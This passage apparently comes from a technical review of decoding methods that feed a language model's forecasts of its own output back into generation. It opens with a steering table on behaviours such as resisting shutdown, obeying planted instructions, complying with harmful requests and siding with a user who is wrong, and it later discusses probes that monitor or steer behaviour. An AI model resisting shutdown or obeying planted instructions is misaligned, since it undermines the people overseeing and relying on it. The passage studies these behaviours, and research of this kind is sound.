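| Taking the immediate reward | 5 / 46 / 89 | 4 / 26 / 77 | 10 / 24 / 60 | 3 / 18 / 69 |
| Seeking wealth | 15 / 43 / 81 | 5 / 13 / 39 | 6 / 8 / 25 | 4 / 13 / 32 |
| Resisting shutdown | 23 / 47 / 78 | 33 / 50 / 70 | 35 / 52 / 63 | 20 / 41 / 70 |
| Complying with a harmful request | 29 / 70 / 90 | 36 / 48 / 72 | 3 / 16 / 43 | 32 / 52 / 66 |
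| Obeying a planted instruction | 28 / 62 / 82 | 73 / 79 / 88 | 58 / 85 / 94 | 78 / 86 / 93 |
| Siding with a user in the wrong | 14 / 70 / 94 | 33 / 70 / 88 | 43 / 59 / 87 | 40 / 66 / 88 |

Steering moved every behaviour in the intended direction on every model. Without steering, the DeepSeek model refused harmful requests about 30% of the time, averaged over many prompts, and steering raised that rate to 71% or lowered it to 10%. Other effects were small, such as the 7-point drop in how often Qwen3-14B obeyed planted instructions.

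The method can work with badly calibrated forecasts because it uses only the order of the candidates. A probe whose estimates were all 20 points too low would choose the same sentences, but multiplying word probabilities by those estimates would give the wrong weights. The probes are trained on unsteered completions, so their scores predict what the model would do without steering and are a poor guide to how often the steered model will refuse.

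Choosing among the model's own sentences also limits how far the text can drift from the model's normal output. With ten candidates, no sentence can become more than ten times as likely as before, because the program can pick it only if the model has sampled it. Activation steering, the usual alternative, adds a vector to the model's activations during generation and has no such limit. In a comparison of the two methods, activation steering raised perplexity in 9 of 12 settings, while Future Probe Controlled Generation, which chooses among candidates, raised it in 1.

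However, activation steering was often stronger on the larger models. On gpt-oss-20b, it had the larger effect on three behaviours but made nearly all outputs unusable on the other three. When the new method pushed gpt-oss-20b towards wealth-seeking, 18% of replies also had to be discarded for not following the required format. Format and perplexity are narrow measures of quality, since neither shows whether the reasoning is still correct.

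The main practical limitation is the extra computation, because the program generates about ten sentences for each one it keeps. Choosing between just two candidates had a noticeable effect, and using more candidates generally had a larger one. Successful steering doesn't settle whether a probe used this way counts as a causal self-model.

A program can also look ahead without a probe or a target behaviour. In *Cautious Next Token Prediction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the program measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. When the spread is wide, the program samples several continuations up to the next punctuation mark and keeps the one with the lowest perplexity under the same model. This resembles lowering the temperature, but for phrases instead of single tokens. Suppose one word has probability 0.6 and leads to ten equally likely second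 words, while another has probability 0.4 and leads to only one. Greedy decoding picks the first word, but comparing two-word phrases favours the other, because its only phrase has probability 0.4 and each phrase starting with the first word has probability 0.06.

On 200 competition mathematics problems, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 41.5% to 47.1% but tripled the number of generated tokens. The gain on commonsense questions was about one point. The paper's proof that the method helps assumes that a correct continuation always has lower perplexity than the incorrect ones, which is false when the model is confident in a wrong answer.

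### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding uses forecasts to save time and corrects them so that they don't change the output distribution. In *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022), a small, fast model drafts several tokens, and a large model then checks them in one pass. The accept-or-replace rule is the one described earlier for extra prediction heads.

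The draft model proposes "I" with probability 0.8, but the large model gives it only 0.6, so the program accepts "I" with probability 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. It always accepts "The" and "Here", because the draft model gives them less probability than the large model does. In total, it accepts 0.60 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 80% of proposals.

In the remaining 20% of cases, the program draws a replacement from the words to which the draft gave too little probability. The shortfalls are 0.15 for "The" and 0.05 for "Here", which rescale to 0.75 and 0.25. The final probabilities therefore match p exactly, with 0.60 for "I", 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.30 for "The", and 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.10 for "Here".

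The choice of replacement distribution matters. If the program drew from p after a rejection, "I" could be drawn again, and its total probability would be 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.72 instead of the 0.6 that p assigns it.

The quality of the forecast affects only the speed. If the program accepts each drafted token with probability α, independently of the others, a draft of γ tokens yields on average (1 − α^(γ+1))/(1 − α) tokens per pass of the large model, or about 3.7 when α = 0.8 and γ = 5. In a translation experiment, a 77-million-parameter model drafted for an 11-billion-parameter one. At temperature 1, the program accepted 62% of drafted tokens and ran 2.6 times as fast. A draft model ten times larger raised acceptance to 71% but ran so slowly that the speed-up fell to 1.4. Even a lookup table that predicted each word from the previous one achieved 20% acceptance and a speed-up of 1.25.

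With the same random numbers, two draft models may still lead to different texts, even though the probability of each text is the same in both cases. Greedy decoding has no randomness, so the text should be identical with either draft model.

### Relaxing the check

Some developers let the output change to gain speed, which can result in arithmetic mixing. *DIVERSED* (Wang, Kasa and colleagues, 2026) checks drafts against a weighted average of p and q instead of p, and the output then follows that average exactly. With equal weights in the example, the program accepts 90% of drafts, and the output probabilities are (0.70, 0.225, 0.075). The forecast comes from a smaller model, so the results concern mixing in general, not self-forecasts.

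With a fixed weight, acceptance on school mathematics problems rose from 44.6% to 69.5% for a pair of Llama models, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. For a pair of Qwen models, accuracy fell from 91% to 86%. The full method trains a small network to choose the weight at every token, which raised the Qwen pair's accuracy to 88%. The learned weights did not transfer well between tasks. With a network trained on news summaries, the Llama pair's accuracy on mathematics dropped to 62%.

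Other shortcuts replace the output distribution almost entirely with the draft's. One, used in the Medusa system, accepts any drafted token that is plausible enough under the large model. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* shows that the output then follows the draft's distribution q, restricted to the plausible tokens. If all three words in the example qualify, the output distribution is (0.8, 0.15, 0.05), the same as with λ = 1. A related method was less accurate than sampling from the large model's own plausible tokens, by 0.38 points on easy mathematics problems and 6.67 points on hard ones.

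To find out which part of the mixing caused the harm, the same study capped the probability of every token that the draft overrated at a fixed multiple of the large model's probability. Across the mixing weights tested, mixed sampling solved 75% to 76% of programming problems with the cap and 50% to 66% without it. Most of the harm apparently came from tokens that the draft badly overrated. A similar cap might make it safer to mix in a self-forecast, but nobody appears to have tested this.

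### Models that draft for themselves

A self-drafting model comes closer to using its own forecast. *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion* (2026) traces the idea to Stern and colleagues, who in 2018 added prediction heads to a model and had the same model check the heads' drafts. This check worked only for greedy decoding. Later systems extended self-drafting to sampling by combining it with the accept-or-replace rule.

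In a version of Medusa for Llama 3.1 8B that Anand and colleagues used, the model's ordinary output supplies the first token, and six extra heads forecast the next six. *EntMTP* (2026) describes a weakness of these heads. Each predicts its token without knowing what the others drafted. If a text could continue with "New York" or "Los Angeles" with equal probability, independent draws would produce "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. The check would catch these errors, but generation would be slower. A later design, Hydra, lets each head see the tokens already drafted.

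A model can also draft by doing only part of its usual computation. *WaveFront Decoding* (2026) describes one earlier method that skips some of the network's layers and another that trains the early layers to produce usable drafts. Its own method applies to looped models, which run the same block of layers many times for each token. It reads a draft token after a few loops, saves the unfinished state, and later checks all the drafted tokens together by completing their remaining loops.

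Some self-drafting systems retrain an ordinary model so that the same weights can draft a block of tokens at once and then check them one by one. The check preserves the retrained model's distribution, but the output may differ from the original model's because retraining changed the weights. *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion* does not count such systems as lossless for this reason.

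Rounding makes the guarantee slightly weaker in practice. Checking several tokens at once can change the order in which numbers are added, which may change which of two nearly equal tokens ranks higher. *SpecPilot* (2026) compared greedy outputs at the first point where they diverged and found that the two candidate tokens' log-probabilities differed by at most 0.232, so one was at most about 1.26 times as likely as the other. A developer therefore can't test for exactness by requiring identical text, because a correct system can fail, or by comparing task accuracy, because a faulty system can pass.

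## Feeding unfinished predictions back as inputs

A program can also feed a model's prediction back as part of its input before choosing a token. The model reads each token as a vector, called an embedding. The program can average the embeddings of several tokens, weighted by the tokens' predicted probabilities, and give the model this average, called a soft input, in place of the embedding of a single chosen token.

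The sampler has the next-token distribution, but the network's next input normally does not include it. If the program draws "The" from the earlier distribution of 0.6 for "I", 0.3 for "The" and 0.1 for "Here", the next input is just "The", as it would be if "The" had been nearly certain. Some of the omitted information remains in the activations from the previous step, which the network can still use, but a soft input supplies it directly.

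### Soft Thinking

*Soft Thinking* (2025) feeds the whole distribution back as the next input while the model reasons. In the example, the input would be 0.6 times the embedding of "I", plus 0.3 times that of "The", plus 0.1 times that of "Here". The method needs no extra training, and the paper reports higher accuracy and shorter outputs on mathematics and coding problems.

*SofT-GRPO* (2025), which adds reinforcement learning to the method, explains why it might work. The exact probability of an answer is a sum over every possible path of reasoning, and the number of paths multiplies with each token. Three options at each of ten steps give 59,049 paths. Replacing the options at each step with their average embedding leaves only one path to compute. This would be exact if the network were linear, meaning that its output for an average of inputs equalled the average of its outputs. Real networks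 aren't linear, so the size of the error has to be measured. *SofT-GRPO* also suggests that models can handle these blends because the blends stay within the region spanned by ordinary token embeddings. But a point in that region can still be unlike anything in the training data, and *SofT-GRPO* notes that reasoning may degrade or become repetitive on unfamiliar blends.

*LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) also disputes the claim that a soft input lets a model explore several paths at once. It examined what models do internally with soft inputs and found that they mostly follow the most probable token in the blend. To address this, the paper adds random noise to the log-probabilities before computing the weights, a technique known as Gumbel-Softmax. Each token's chance of getting the largest weight then equals its original probability, so "The" would get the largest weight 30% of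 the time. This improved results across eight reasoning benchmarks, which suggests that soft inputs work better when they contain something close to a sampled token.

### Mixture of Inputs

*Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Mixture of Inputs. The program samples and outputs a token as usual, then blends that token with the distribution it was drawn from and uses the blend as the next input. Feeding the distribution back this way affects only later tokens.

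They derive the blending weights from Bayes' rule. The distribution p acts as a prior belief about the weights, with a strength of H, and the sampled token counts as an observation with a strength of β + 1 − H. The average of the updated belief gives token i the weight

w_i = [H p_i + (β + 1 − H) y_i] / (β + 1)

Here y_i is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for all others, and β is a setting whose larger values favour the sampled token more. H is the normalized entropy of p, which is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when every token is equally likely.

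If the vocabulary contained only the three words in the example, H would be 0.82. With β = 1 and "The" as the sampled token, the weights would be 0.245 for "I", 0.714 for "The" and 0.041 for "Here". The blend is much milder with a realistic vocabulary, because H is the entropy divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. With 100,000 tokens and the same three probabilities, H falls to 0.078 and "The" gets a weight of 0.973. Under the formula given by Zhuang and colleagues, the weights approach p as H approaches 1 only if β is close to 0, although they state this without the condition on β. At β = 1, at least half the weight stays on the sampled token however uncertain the model is.

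They tested the method on competition mathematics, arithmetic puzzles, graduate-level science questions and programming. The table shows how average accuracy (%) across the four tasks varied with what the next input contained.

| Model | Sampled token | Distribution only | Mixture of Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 72.86 | 60.96 | 74.15 |
| Nemotron-Super-49B | 53.09 | 46.97 | 55.45 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 40.09 | 41.36 | 41.65 |
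| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 58.28 | 47.90 | 60.33 |

The average gain was 1.8 percentage points. Accuracy rose in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task and fell by 0.23 points in the other, contrary to the claim in the paper's text that it never fell. QwQ-32B generated tokens only about 4% more slowly.

Part of the gain may come from tuning. On the mathematics and arithmetic tasks, Zhuang and colleagues report each method's best configuration, and their method had 72 configurations, compared with 12 for ordinary sampling, because of its extra setting, β. The average gain was 2.3 points on those two tasks and 1.3 on the other two, where they fixed the settings. Their method still did better in almost every case when they averaged over all configurations, so tuning is unlikely to explain the whole effect. β values of 1 or less worked better on competition mathematics, and larger values worked better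 on the arithmetic puzzles.

Feeding back the distribution alone lowered accuracy in 12 of the 16 combinations, probably because the network has no record of which token the program wrote. If the distribution favors "I" but the program writes "The", the next input still mostly represents "I", and the model may continue a different sentence from the one in the text. The largest drops were in programming, where a single inconsistent token can break the answer. DAPO-Qwen-32B's accuracy there fell from 54.0% to 23.9%.

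This blend uses the same formula as Soft Thinking, so the two sets of results conflict. Some of the difference may arise because Soft Thinking uses blends for the reasoning, where exact wording matters less.

### How a masked diffusion model writes

In a left-to-right model, a soft input carries a forecast of only one token. Diffusion language models predict every unwritten token at each step, so their feedback is closer to a forecast of the model's full output.

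A masked diffusion model begins its reply as a row of identical mask tokens, placeholders for words it has yet to choose. The network reads the prompt and the whole row, then predicts a probability distribution over tokens for every masked position at once. The program replaces some of the masks with predicted tokens. The network then reads the partly filled row and predicts again, until no masks remain. Under a common schedule with four steps, each remaining mask has a 1/4 chance of becoming a token at the first step, then 1/3, 1/2 and 1, so the program fills about a quarter of the reply each time. Many systems first fill the positions where the network's predictions are most confident. To train such a model, developers hide a random share of the tokens in existing texts and teach the network to restore them.

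Suppose the network gives one position in the reply a 50% chance of being "share", 30% of "provide" and 20% of "write", and the program leaves that position masked. These probabilities are a forecast of what the model will eventually write there, though tokens filled in elsewhere may change the sentence and make the forecast wrong. Standard decoding discards the forecast, so at the next step the position holds the same mask embedding as every other undecided position.

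### Self-conditioning

The idea of keeping such predictions comes from an earlier diffusion model for images and image captions. In *Analog Bits*, Chen, Zhang and Hinton (2022) represented images and text as bits and trained a network to turn random noise into those bits gradually. At every step, the network estimates the finished data. Normally, the program moves a little way towards the estimate and then discards it. With self-conditioning, the program instead keeps the estimate after this move and attaches it to the network's next input. This adds almost no computation to generation, since the network has already made the estimate.

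During training, the network sees each example at one random noise level, so there is no previous step to supply an estimate. About half the time, Chen and colleagues therefore run the network twice. In the first pass, the network receives zeros in place of an estimate and produces its own. In the second, it receives that estimate with the same noisy data, and they update the weights using only this pass. The rest of the time, they train with a single pass that uses zeros. This makes training take less than 25% longer.

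The network needs some training without feedback because generation starts with no earlier estimate. The first training pass also has to produce a usable estimate from zeros. A network that always received feedback in training might depend on it.

Training still differs from generation because the estimate used in training comes from a pass that received no feedback. During generation, every estimate after the first comes from a pass that had already used an earlier one, so the network is never trained on these chains of feedback.

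*Large Flow Language Models* (Chavan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses self-conditioning in a text model with up to 8 billion parameters. The model starts from random vectors and moves them towards token embeddings. If every position moved at the same pace over four steps, each vector would cover 1/4, then 1/3, 1/2 and finally all of the remaining distance to the average embedding that the network currently predicts. The prediction therefore influences later steps even without self-conditioning, which also supplies it as a separate input. Chavan and colleagues use self-conditioning to improve text quality, but their headline comparisons with other models do not isolate its effect.

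### Soft-masking

Hersche, Moor-Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Soft-Masked Diffusion Language Models*, bring this kind of feedback to masked diffusion. At each position that stays masked, the next input is

(1 − λ) m + λ (π₁v₁ + … + π_k v_k)

where m is the mask embedding, v₁ to v_k are the embeddings of the k most probable tokens, and π₁ to π_k are their probabilities, rescaled to sum to one. The weight λ sets how much the forecast counts against the mask. With λ = 0.1, the undecided position from the example would receive 90% mask, 5% "share", 3% "provide" and 2% "write". Positions that already hold a token don't change.

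A formula with three learned parameters sets the weight λ separately for each position. The weight approaches a learned maximum when the prediction is confident and falls towards zero when it is uncertain, so an uncertain prediction barely changes the mask. Training uses two passes, as in self-conditioning, and turns the feedback on at random.

Hersche and colleagues report that a 169-million-parameter model trained from scratch with soft-masking wrote better text. They also fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Dream-7B and Dream-Coder-7B, and saw gains on programming tests, mainly when the models had few steps to write in. With few steps, a model fixes many tokens at once, so it makes sense that information about undecided positions would matter more.

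### Linear and spherical blends

Nigam, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Interpolation*, argue that soft-masking should not blend the mask embedding and the predicted embedding linearly. In the 169-million-parameter model they studied, token embeddings all have roughly the same length, so they lie near the surface of a sphere. The mask embedding and the average predicted embedding point about 73° apart. A linear blend of the two falls inside the sphere, which makes it shorter than the vectors the network usually receives. Spherical blending instead rotates the mask embedding towards the prediction without changing its length.

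Nigam and colleagues took a model already trained for a million steps and trained it for 7,000 more, with no feedback, linear feedback or spherical feedback. They turned feedback on about half the time. The model then wrote texts of 1,024 tokens.

They scored the texts with MAUVE, which measures how closely a set of generated texts resembles a set of human ones. It converts each text into a vector, sorts the vectors into clusters and compares how the two sets are spread across the clusters. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher scores mean the sets are more alike.

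| Denoising steps | No feedback | Linear | Spherical | Gain of spherical over linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.0086 | 0.0091 | 0.0117 | 28% |
| 128 | 0.0116 | 0.0148 | 0.0189 | 28% |
| 256 | 0.0176 | 0.0231 | 0.0354 | 54% |
| 512 | 0.0199 | 0.0264 | 0.0412 | 56% |

These gains are relatively large, but every score is below 0.05, so even the best texts were far from human writing by this measure. The 512-step row comes from a single run, and at 256 steps the 95% confidence intervals for linear and spherical blending overlap. The perplexity results are stronger evidence because their intervals do not overlap. When a larger model, GPT-2-large, scored the 256-step texts, their perplexity was 66.2 without feedback, 62.5 with linear feedback and 53.7 with spherical feedback. Linear feedback therefore also produced better text than no feedback, despite the paper's subtitle, "Why Predictive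 Feedback Fails in Diffusion Language Models".

### Why the learned weights are so small

During the extra training, the average λ fell from about 0.13 to 0.030 with linear blending and 0.056 with spherical blending. Nigam and colleagues conclude that training pushed both kinds of feedback towards zero. Perplexity on the masked texts supports this. It was 24.20 without feedback, 24.32 with linear feedback and 24.24 with spherical feedback, so feedback didn't help the model restore hidden tokens.

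The two-pass procedure may explain why. Both passes read the same partly masked text, so the forecast saves the network some computation but contains nothing it could not work out from its input. A model that has already trained for a million steps without the forecast may have little use for it, and 7,000 steps may be too few to learn to use it. Hersche and colleagues trained for another 100,000 steps when they added soft-masking to an existing model.

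The perplexity of the generated text was 17% to 20% lower with spherical feedback than with no feedback, even though the feedback weight λ averaged only 0.056. Small changes to the input may add up over dozens of steps, or the extra training may have improved the network in a way that doesn't depend on feedback during generation. Turning the feedback off in the trained model would help to separate these explanations, but Nigam and colleagues do not report such a test. λ also varies with confidence, so it could be close to zero at most positions and much higher at a few.

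With weights this small, the length lost in linear blending seems unlikely to account for the whole difference in quality, unless λ is much larger at the positions that matter. If the mask and predicted embeddings are equally long and 73° apart, an even blend is 20% shorter than either, but a blend at λ = 0.03 is only 2% shorter.

Nigam and colleagues take the higher spherical weight as a sign that this feedback was more useful to the model, but the comparison is weak evidence for that. In a separate test early in training, they changed only the number of rounds used to compute the spherical average. The average λ was 0.059 with one round, 0.035 with three and 0.060 with five, although the three versions performed almost equally well. The two weights also measure different things, since the spherical weight is a fraction of an arc and the other is a share of a sum.

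### A limit on the mixing weight

*Latent Refinement Decoding* (2025) feeds predictions back into existing diffusion models without retraining them, so the developer has to set the weight by hand. At each undecided position, the weight on the forecast is

α = r_f (1 − H)

where H is again the normalized entropy and r_f is the largest weight allowed, usually between 0.1 and 0.2.

This cap limits how far an undecided position's input can move in one step. A weighted average of token embeddings can't be longer than the longest of them, E_max. Its distance from the mask embedding is therefore at most E_max + E_mask, where E_mask is the length of the mask embedding. The blend covers at most a fraction r_f of that distance, so it stays within r_f (E_max + E_mask) of the mask. Two consecutive blends both lie within this radius, which means that they can be at most

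2 r_f (E_max + E_mask)

apart. The paper gives a mask length of 0.334. If the longest token embedding had length 1, the limit would be about 0.27 at r_f = 0.1 and 2.7 at r_f = 1.

The bound limits changes in the network's input but does not guarantee that its predictions will settle. To bound the predictions as well, *Latent Refinement Decoding* assumes that the model's confidence at any position usually changes by no more than K times the largest change in the input. K need not be below 1, so small changes could still grow from step to step. The bound also does not apply when the program fixes a token, because the input then jumps from a blend near the mask to a full token embedding, however small r_f is.

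In the tested models, the predictions usually settle quickly. The program first updates all the blends without fixing any tokens, until consecutive predictions barely differ or it has taken 20 steps. On one set of programming problems, the predictions settled by the second step in 69% of cases. Once they settle, the model's predictions roughly match the ones it was just given, which is close to a fixed point, although a stable prediction can still be wrong. After this phase, the program fixes the token at the position where the model is most confident at each step and keeps the other positions as blends.

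Feeding the forecast back raised Dream-Instruct-7B's accuracy from 56.1% to 60.9% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and from 80.2% to 82.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Replacing the forecast with random noise of similar size, at r_f = 0.1, cut accuracy to 49.2% on HumanEval and 70.4% on GSM8K, so the benefit came from the forecast's content, not from disturbing the input. Removing the weighting by confidence lowered accuracy on GSM8K to 76.8%, below the result with no feedback.

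The reported speed-ups of up to 10.6 times come mainly from stopping early, once the predictions are stable. Without early stopping, Dream-Instruct-7B ran at most 1.2 times as fast as before, with almost the same accuracy.

Too much feedback makes the model collapse. In a test on another model, LLaDA-Instruct-8B, accuracy on GSM8K fell to 14% at the strongest setting.

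## Self-models that monitor and self-models that cause

A network can receive a prediction of its own outputs at every step and learn not to use it. A self-model helps cause a behaviour if changing the self-model's output, with everything else held fixed, changes that behaviour. Otherwise, it only monitors the behaviour.

### What correlation leaves open

Suppose a display shows "refuse" or "comply" with each reply and is always right. The display might cause the reply, if the software reads it and makes the model follow it. The two might instead have a common cause, such as activations that represent a request for copyrighted text. Or the reply might cause the display, if the software checks whether the finished reply is a refusal and sets the display to match before showing both to the user.

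Someone who only watched the display and the replies could not tell these arrangements apart. Switching the display from "comply" to "refuse" would change the reply only if the software followed the display. If the same activations caused both the display and the reply, editing those activations would change both. If the software set the display by checking the finished reply, editing the reply before the check would change the display.

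*Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026), an anonymous workshop submission, formalizes this argument for verbal reports. Suppose a model reports on its internal state by reading it. A second mechanism could produce the same reports with the same probabilities for each prompt by looking up the prompt in a table, without reading the state. Their reports differ only when someone changes the state and leaves the prompt alone, so accuracy can't show which mechanism a model uses.

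### Removing, setting and swapping

The simplest intervention is to remove the forecast. If the refusal rate stays at 30% without it, the forecast may have had no influence, or the model may have fallen back on a second source of the same information. Removal can also change the refusal rate even when the forecast's content had no influence. A network trained to receive a forecast has to receive something in its place, and a row of zeros may disrupt the network just because they are unfamiliar.

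Setting the forecast to a chosen value shows which way the behaviour moves. If changing it from 30% to 70% raises the refusal rate to 55%, the result is one point on the response function r(f). However, the result holds only for the values tried. Software that blocks a reply whenever the forecast exceeds 90% would not react to a change from 30% to 70%. If the self-model would never produce the chosen value, the test can also reveal an influence that exists only when someone tampers with the forecast.

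Replacing a model's forecast with another model's forecast for the same request tests whether it matters that the forecast is the model's own, and usually avoids implausible values. The test misses the forecast's influence on the output if the two forecasts are nearly the same, which may be common, since Blandfort and Pawar could predict a model's behaviour fairly well from the average behaviour of other models.

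All three tests assume that only the forecast changes. This is easy to arrange when the forecast is a number in a prompt, but harder when it is part of a network's activations, which usually carry other information.

### A draw that decides every reply

A self-model can cause behaviour without changing how often each behaviour occurs. The program described earlier, for example, draws "comply" or "refuse" at the forecast odds of 70% and 30%, then steers the reply exactly to match the draw. Every possible reply is as likely as it would be without the draw, so no one could tell from the replies, however many they collected, that the program had drawn anything.

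Yet the draw decides every reply. The model always refuses if someone sets the draw to "refuse" and never refuses if someone sets it to "comply". The forecast odds are causal too, because setting them to 50/50 would raise the refusal rate to 50%. This program makes the random choice before the first word, whereas ordinary sampling settles the outcome word by word.

Removing the draws doesn't reveal this influence, because the refusal rate is still 30% when the program samples in the ordinary way. Swapping in draws from another model with the same odds can also fail to reveal it, because the rate is again 30%. Detecting the influence requires comparing individual replies with individual draws. After the swap, the replies always match the other model's draws, but they match the original model's discarded draws only 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7), the rate expected by chance.

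A program could also sample a reply normally and then enter "refuse" or "comply" in its log as if it had drawn the outcome beforehand. Its log and replies would have the same statistics as those of the program that does draw the outcome first, but changing the log entry would not affect the reply.

### Drafts and probes

A self-model can be causal for one behaviour and not for another. In speculative decoding, for example, the draft can come from the model's own prediction heads. Those heads are then a self-model that affects the speed of generation but not the distribution of the text.

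The effect also depends on whether one changes the draft's probabilities or the word drawn from them. In the earlier three-word example, suppose someone forces the drafted word to be "I" every time, while the checking step still uses a probability of 0.8 for "I". The program accepts "I" 75% of the time and otherwise picks "The" or "Here", so the output probabilities become about (0.75, 0.19, 0.06) instead of the full model's (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The guarantee holds for any change to the forecast, as long as the checking step takes that change into account.

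A monitoring probe can become a causal self-model without any change to its weights. While a developer only logs the probe's predictions, changing them has no effect on the text. Once a program uses them to choose between candidate sentences, as in Future Probe Controlled Generation, changing them can change which sentence is chosen. Successful steering is evidence that the probe is causal within the larger system, which includes the program that acts on its scores. Steering can succeed even if the activations the probe reads don't drive the behaviour inside the network, and the rhyme experiments below suggest that in some models they don't.

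### Self-monitoring in a small agent

*Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration* (Xie, 2026) offers the most direct comparison between a self-model that affects an agent's decisions and one that doesn't. Xie trained small agents to play a game by reinforcement learning, which rewards actions that turn out well. The agents had between about 26,700 and 38,600 parameters, depending on the design. Each moved around a ring with five pieces of food and two predators, and at each step it could move left, move right or stay. It gained 1 point for eating and lost 5 for getting caught. In a harder version, the predators alternated between fast and slow phases, 30% of the food was poisonous but looked the same as the rest, and the agent's observations were noisy.

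The agent had three self-monitoring modules. The first estimated the agent's confidence and measured surprise, the error in the agent's prediction of its own next internal state. The second predicted the agent's internal state five steps ahead. The third produced a "felt duration" for each step, which adjusted how much the agent valued later rewards.

In the add-on design, the first two modules learned through extra training losses, and the agent received the modules' outputs as extra inputs that it could use or ignore. In the other design, Xie made the agent's decisions depend on the outputs. Low confidence increased the reward for exploring during training, high surprise triggered communication between parts of the network, and the predicted internal state went directly into the layers that choose the action.

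The table gives the average food eaten per death over 20 random seeds. The last two rows are controls: a larger network without modules, and a network whose modules trained on random targets.

| Agent | Standard, 10,000 steps | Standard, 50,000 steps | Harder, 10,000 steps | Harder, 50,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modules as add-ons | 0.75 | 1.34 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Modules on the decision path | – | 1.56 | 0.84 | 1.08 |
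| No self-monitoring | 0.74 | 1.38 | 0.90 | 1.03 |
| Larger network, no modules | 0.86 | 1.33 | 0.93 | 1.18 |
| Modules with random targets | 0.85 | 1.21 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The add-on modules never gave a significant benefit, and their outputs barely changed. In one seed that Xie examined closely, confidence stayed near 0.47 and did not change even when the agent died. Felt duration moved the discount factor, which weights later rewards, only between 0.99009 and 0.99027. Across all seeds, the standard deviation of confidence was at most 0.0051. Xie also ran a version of the setting test, shifting the confidence signal by 0.5, about 100 times that standard deviation. The agent's action probabilities hardly changed, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence below 0.00001.

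That test may have missed part of the influence. As Xie describes it, the test changed a signal and then re-ran the layers that choose the action. But in the add-on design, the signals enter earlier, alongside the observations, so re-running only the final layers would skip the earlier layers that the signals normally pass through. The near-constant outputs are better evidence, because a signal that hardly varies can't guide moment-to-moment choices, wherever it enters.

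According to Xie, the modules gave the agent no new information because they computed their outputs from internal states that it already used to choose its actions. Training therefore put no pressure on the agent to rely on them.

In the harder world, after 50,000 steps, the agent with the modules on its decision path scored 1.08, compared with 0.90 for the add-on design, and did better in 13 of 20 seeds. The difference of 0.62 standard deviations (Cohen's d) fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). The on-path agent did not clearly beat one with no self-monitoring, which scored 1.03 (d = 0.15, p = 0.67). The larger network without modules scored highest, at 1.18, but its lead over the on-path agent was not significant either (p = 0.40). The on-path design may therefore have done little more than avoid harm from the add-ons, and even that harm is uncertain (d = 0.49, p = 0.14).

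Stronger evidence of harm may come from a two-dimensional world that Xie mentions only briefly. In that world, the add-on agent scored 0.041, while the agent without self-monitoring scored 0.057. With 20 seeds each and Xie's reported standard deviations, the gap is about three standard errors. However, none of the agents had learned to survive for long there.

Xie also put one module at a time on the decision path. With only the predicted internal state, the agent scored 1.04, compared with 0.96 for confidence alone and 0.94 for surprise alone. None of these scores differs significantly from the full design's 1.08. Adding the predicted state doubled the number of inputs to the layers that choose actions, and Xie did not test random inputs of the same size, so extra capacity could explain why this module scored highest of the three.

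Putting self-predictions on the decision path also does not prove that the agent used them. The action-choosing layers could have learned to give them almost no weight, just as the add-on agent ignored its extra inputs. Xie does not report the setting test for the on-path design. The study is good evidence that an agent can ignore an attached self-model, but weak evidence that using one improves performance.

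### Self-prediction as a training loss

Even if a self-model has no influence while a network runs, it may have shaped the network during training. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, tested this with networks that classified images and film reviews. They gave each network extra outputs that had to predict its own hidden activations, and added the error of those predictions to the training loss:

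L = w_c L_c + w_s L_s

L_c is the classification error, L_s is the average squared difference between predicted and actual activations, and the two weights set their relative importance. Training can reduce L_s by improving the predictions or by making the activations easier to predict, because both depend on the same network.

The second effect seemed to occur on handwritten digits. Premakumar and colleagues trained networks with 64 to 512 hidden units, ten times for each setting. Self-prediction narrowed the spread of the final layer's weights and lowered a theoretical measure of how many parameters the network effectively uses. Larger values of w_s generally strengthened both changes. Self-prediction also made networks simpler on the other classification tasks.

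The simpler networks did not classify digits more accurately. At the two smallest network sizes, the highest values of w_s stopped the network from learning the digits properly. Premakumar and colleagues suggest that self-prediction acts as regularization, a term for training methods that favour simpler solutions.

They deleted the self-prediction outputs before measuring complexity, so the outputs could not have directly affected the measurement. Under the intervention definition, these outputs only monitor the running network, because no part of it takes them as input. The outputs influenced the network earlier, by changing its weights during training. A developer who removes a self-model from a trained network and sees no change therefore hasn't shown that the network would have been the same if trained without it. Xie's add-on losses could also have affected the network through its weights,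 which is one possible reason for their slight apparent harm.

### Planning a rhyme

A language model may also contain forecasts that nobody built in. The second line of a rhyming couplet is easier to write if its last word is chosen first. If the model's activations represent that word in advance, they contain a forecast of the model's own output, which counts as a plan only if the model uses it when writing the line.

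Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, require a model's representation of a planned word to have two effects. It must cause the model to write that word later (forward planning), and it must shape the words in between so that the planned word fits (backward planning). For instance, after "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and this may cause it to write "Austin" two words later. But this is only forward planning, because the model would write "is" in between whatever the capital was called.

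Researchers have described a 2025 experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, as the first causal evidence that a model can plan a later word and choose the words before it to fit. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The experimenters found an internal feature for "rabbit" before the model had written the second line. Changing that feature altered both the final word and the words leading up to it.

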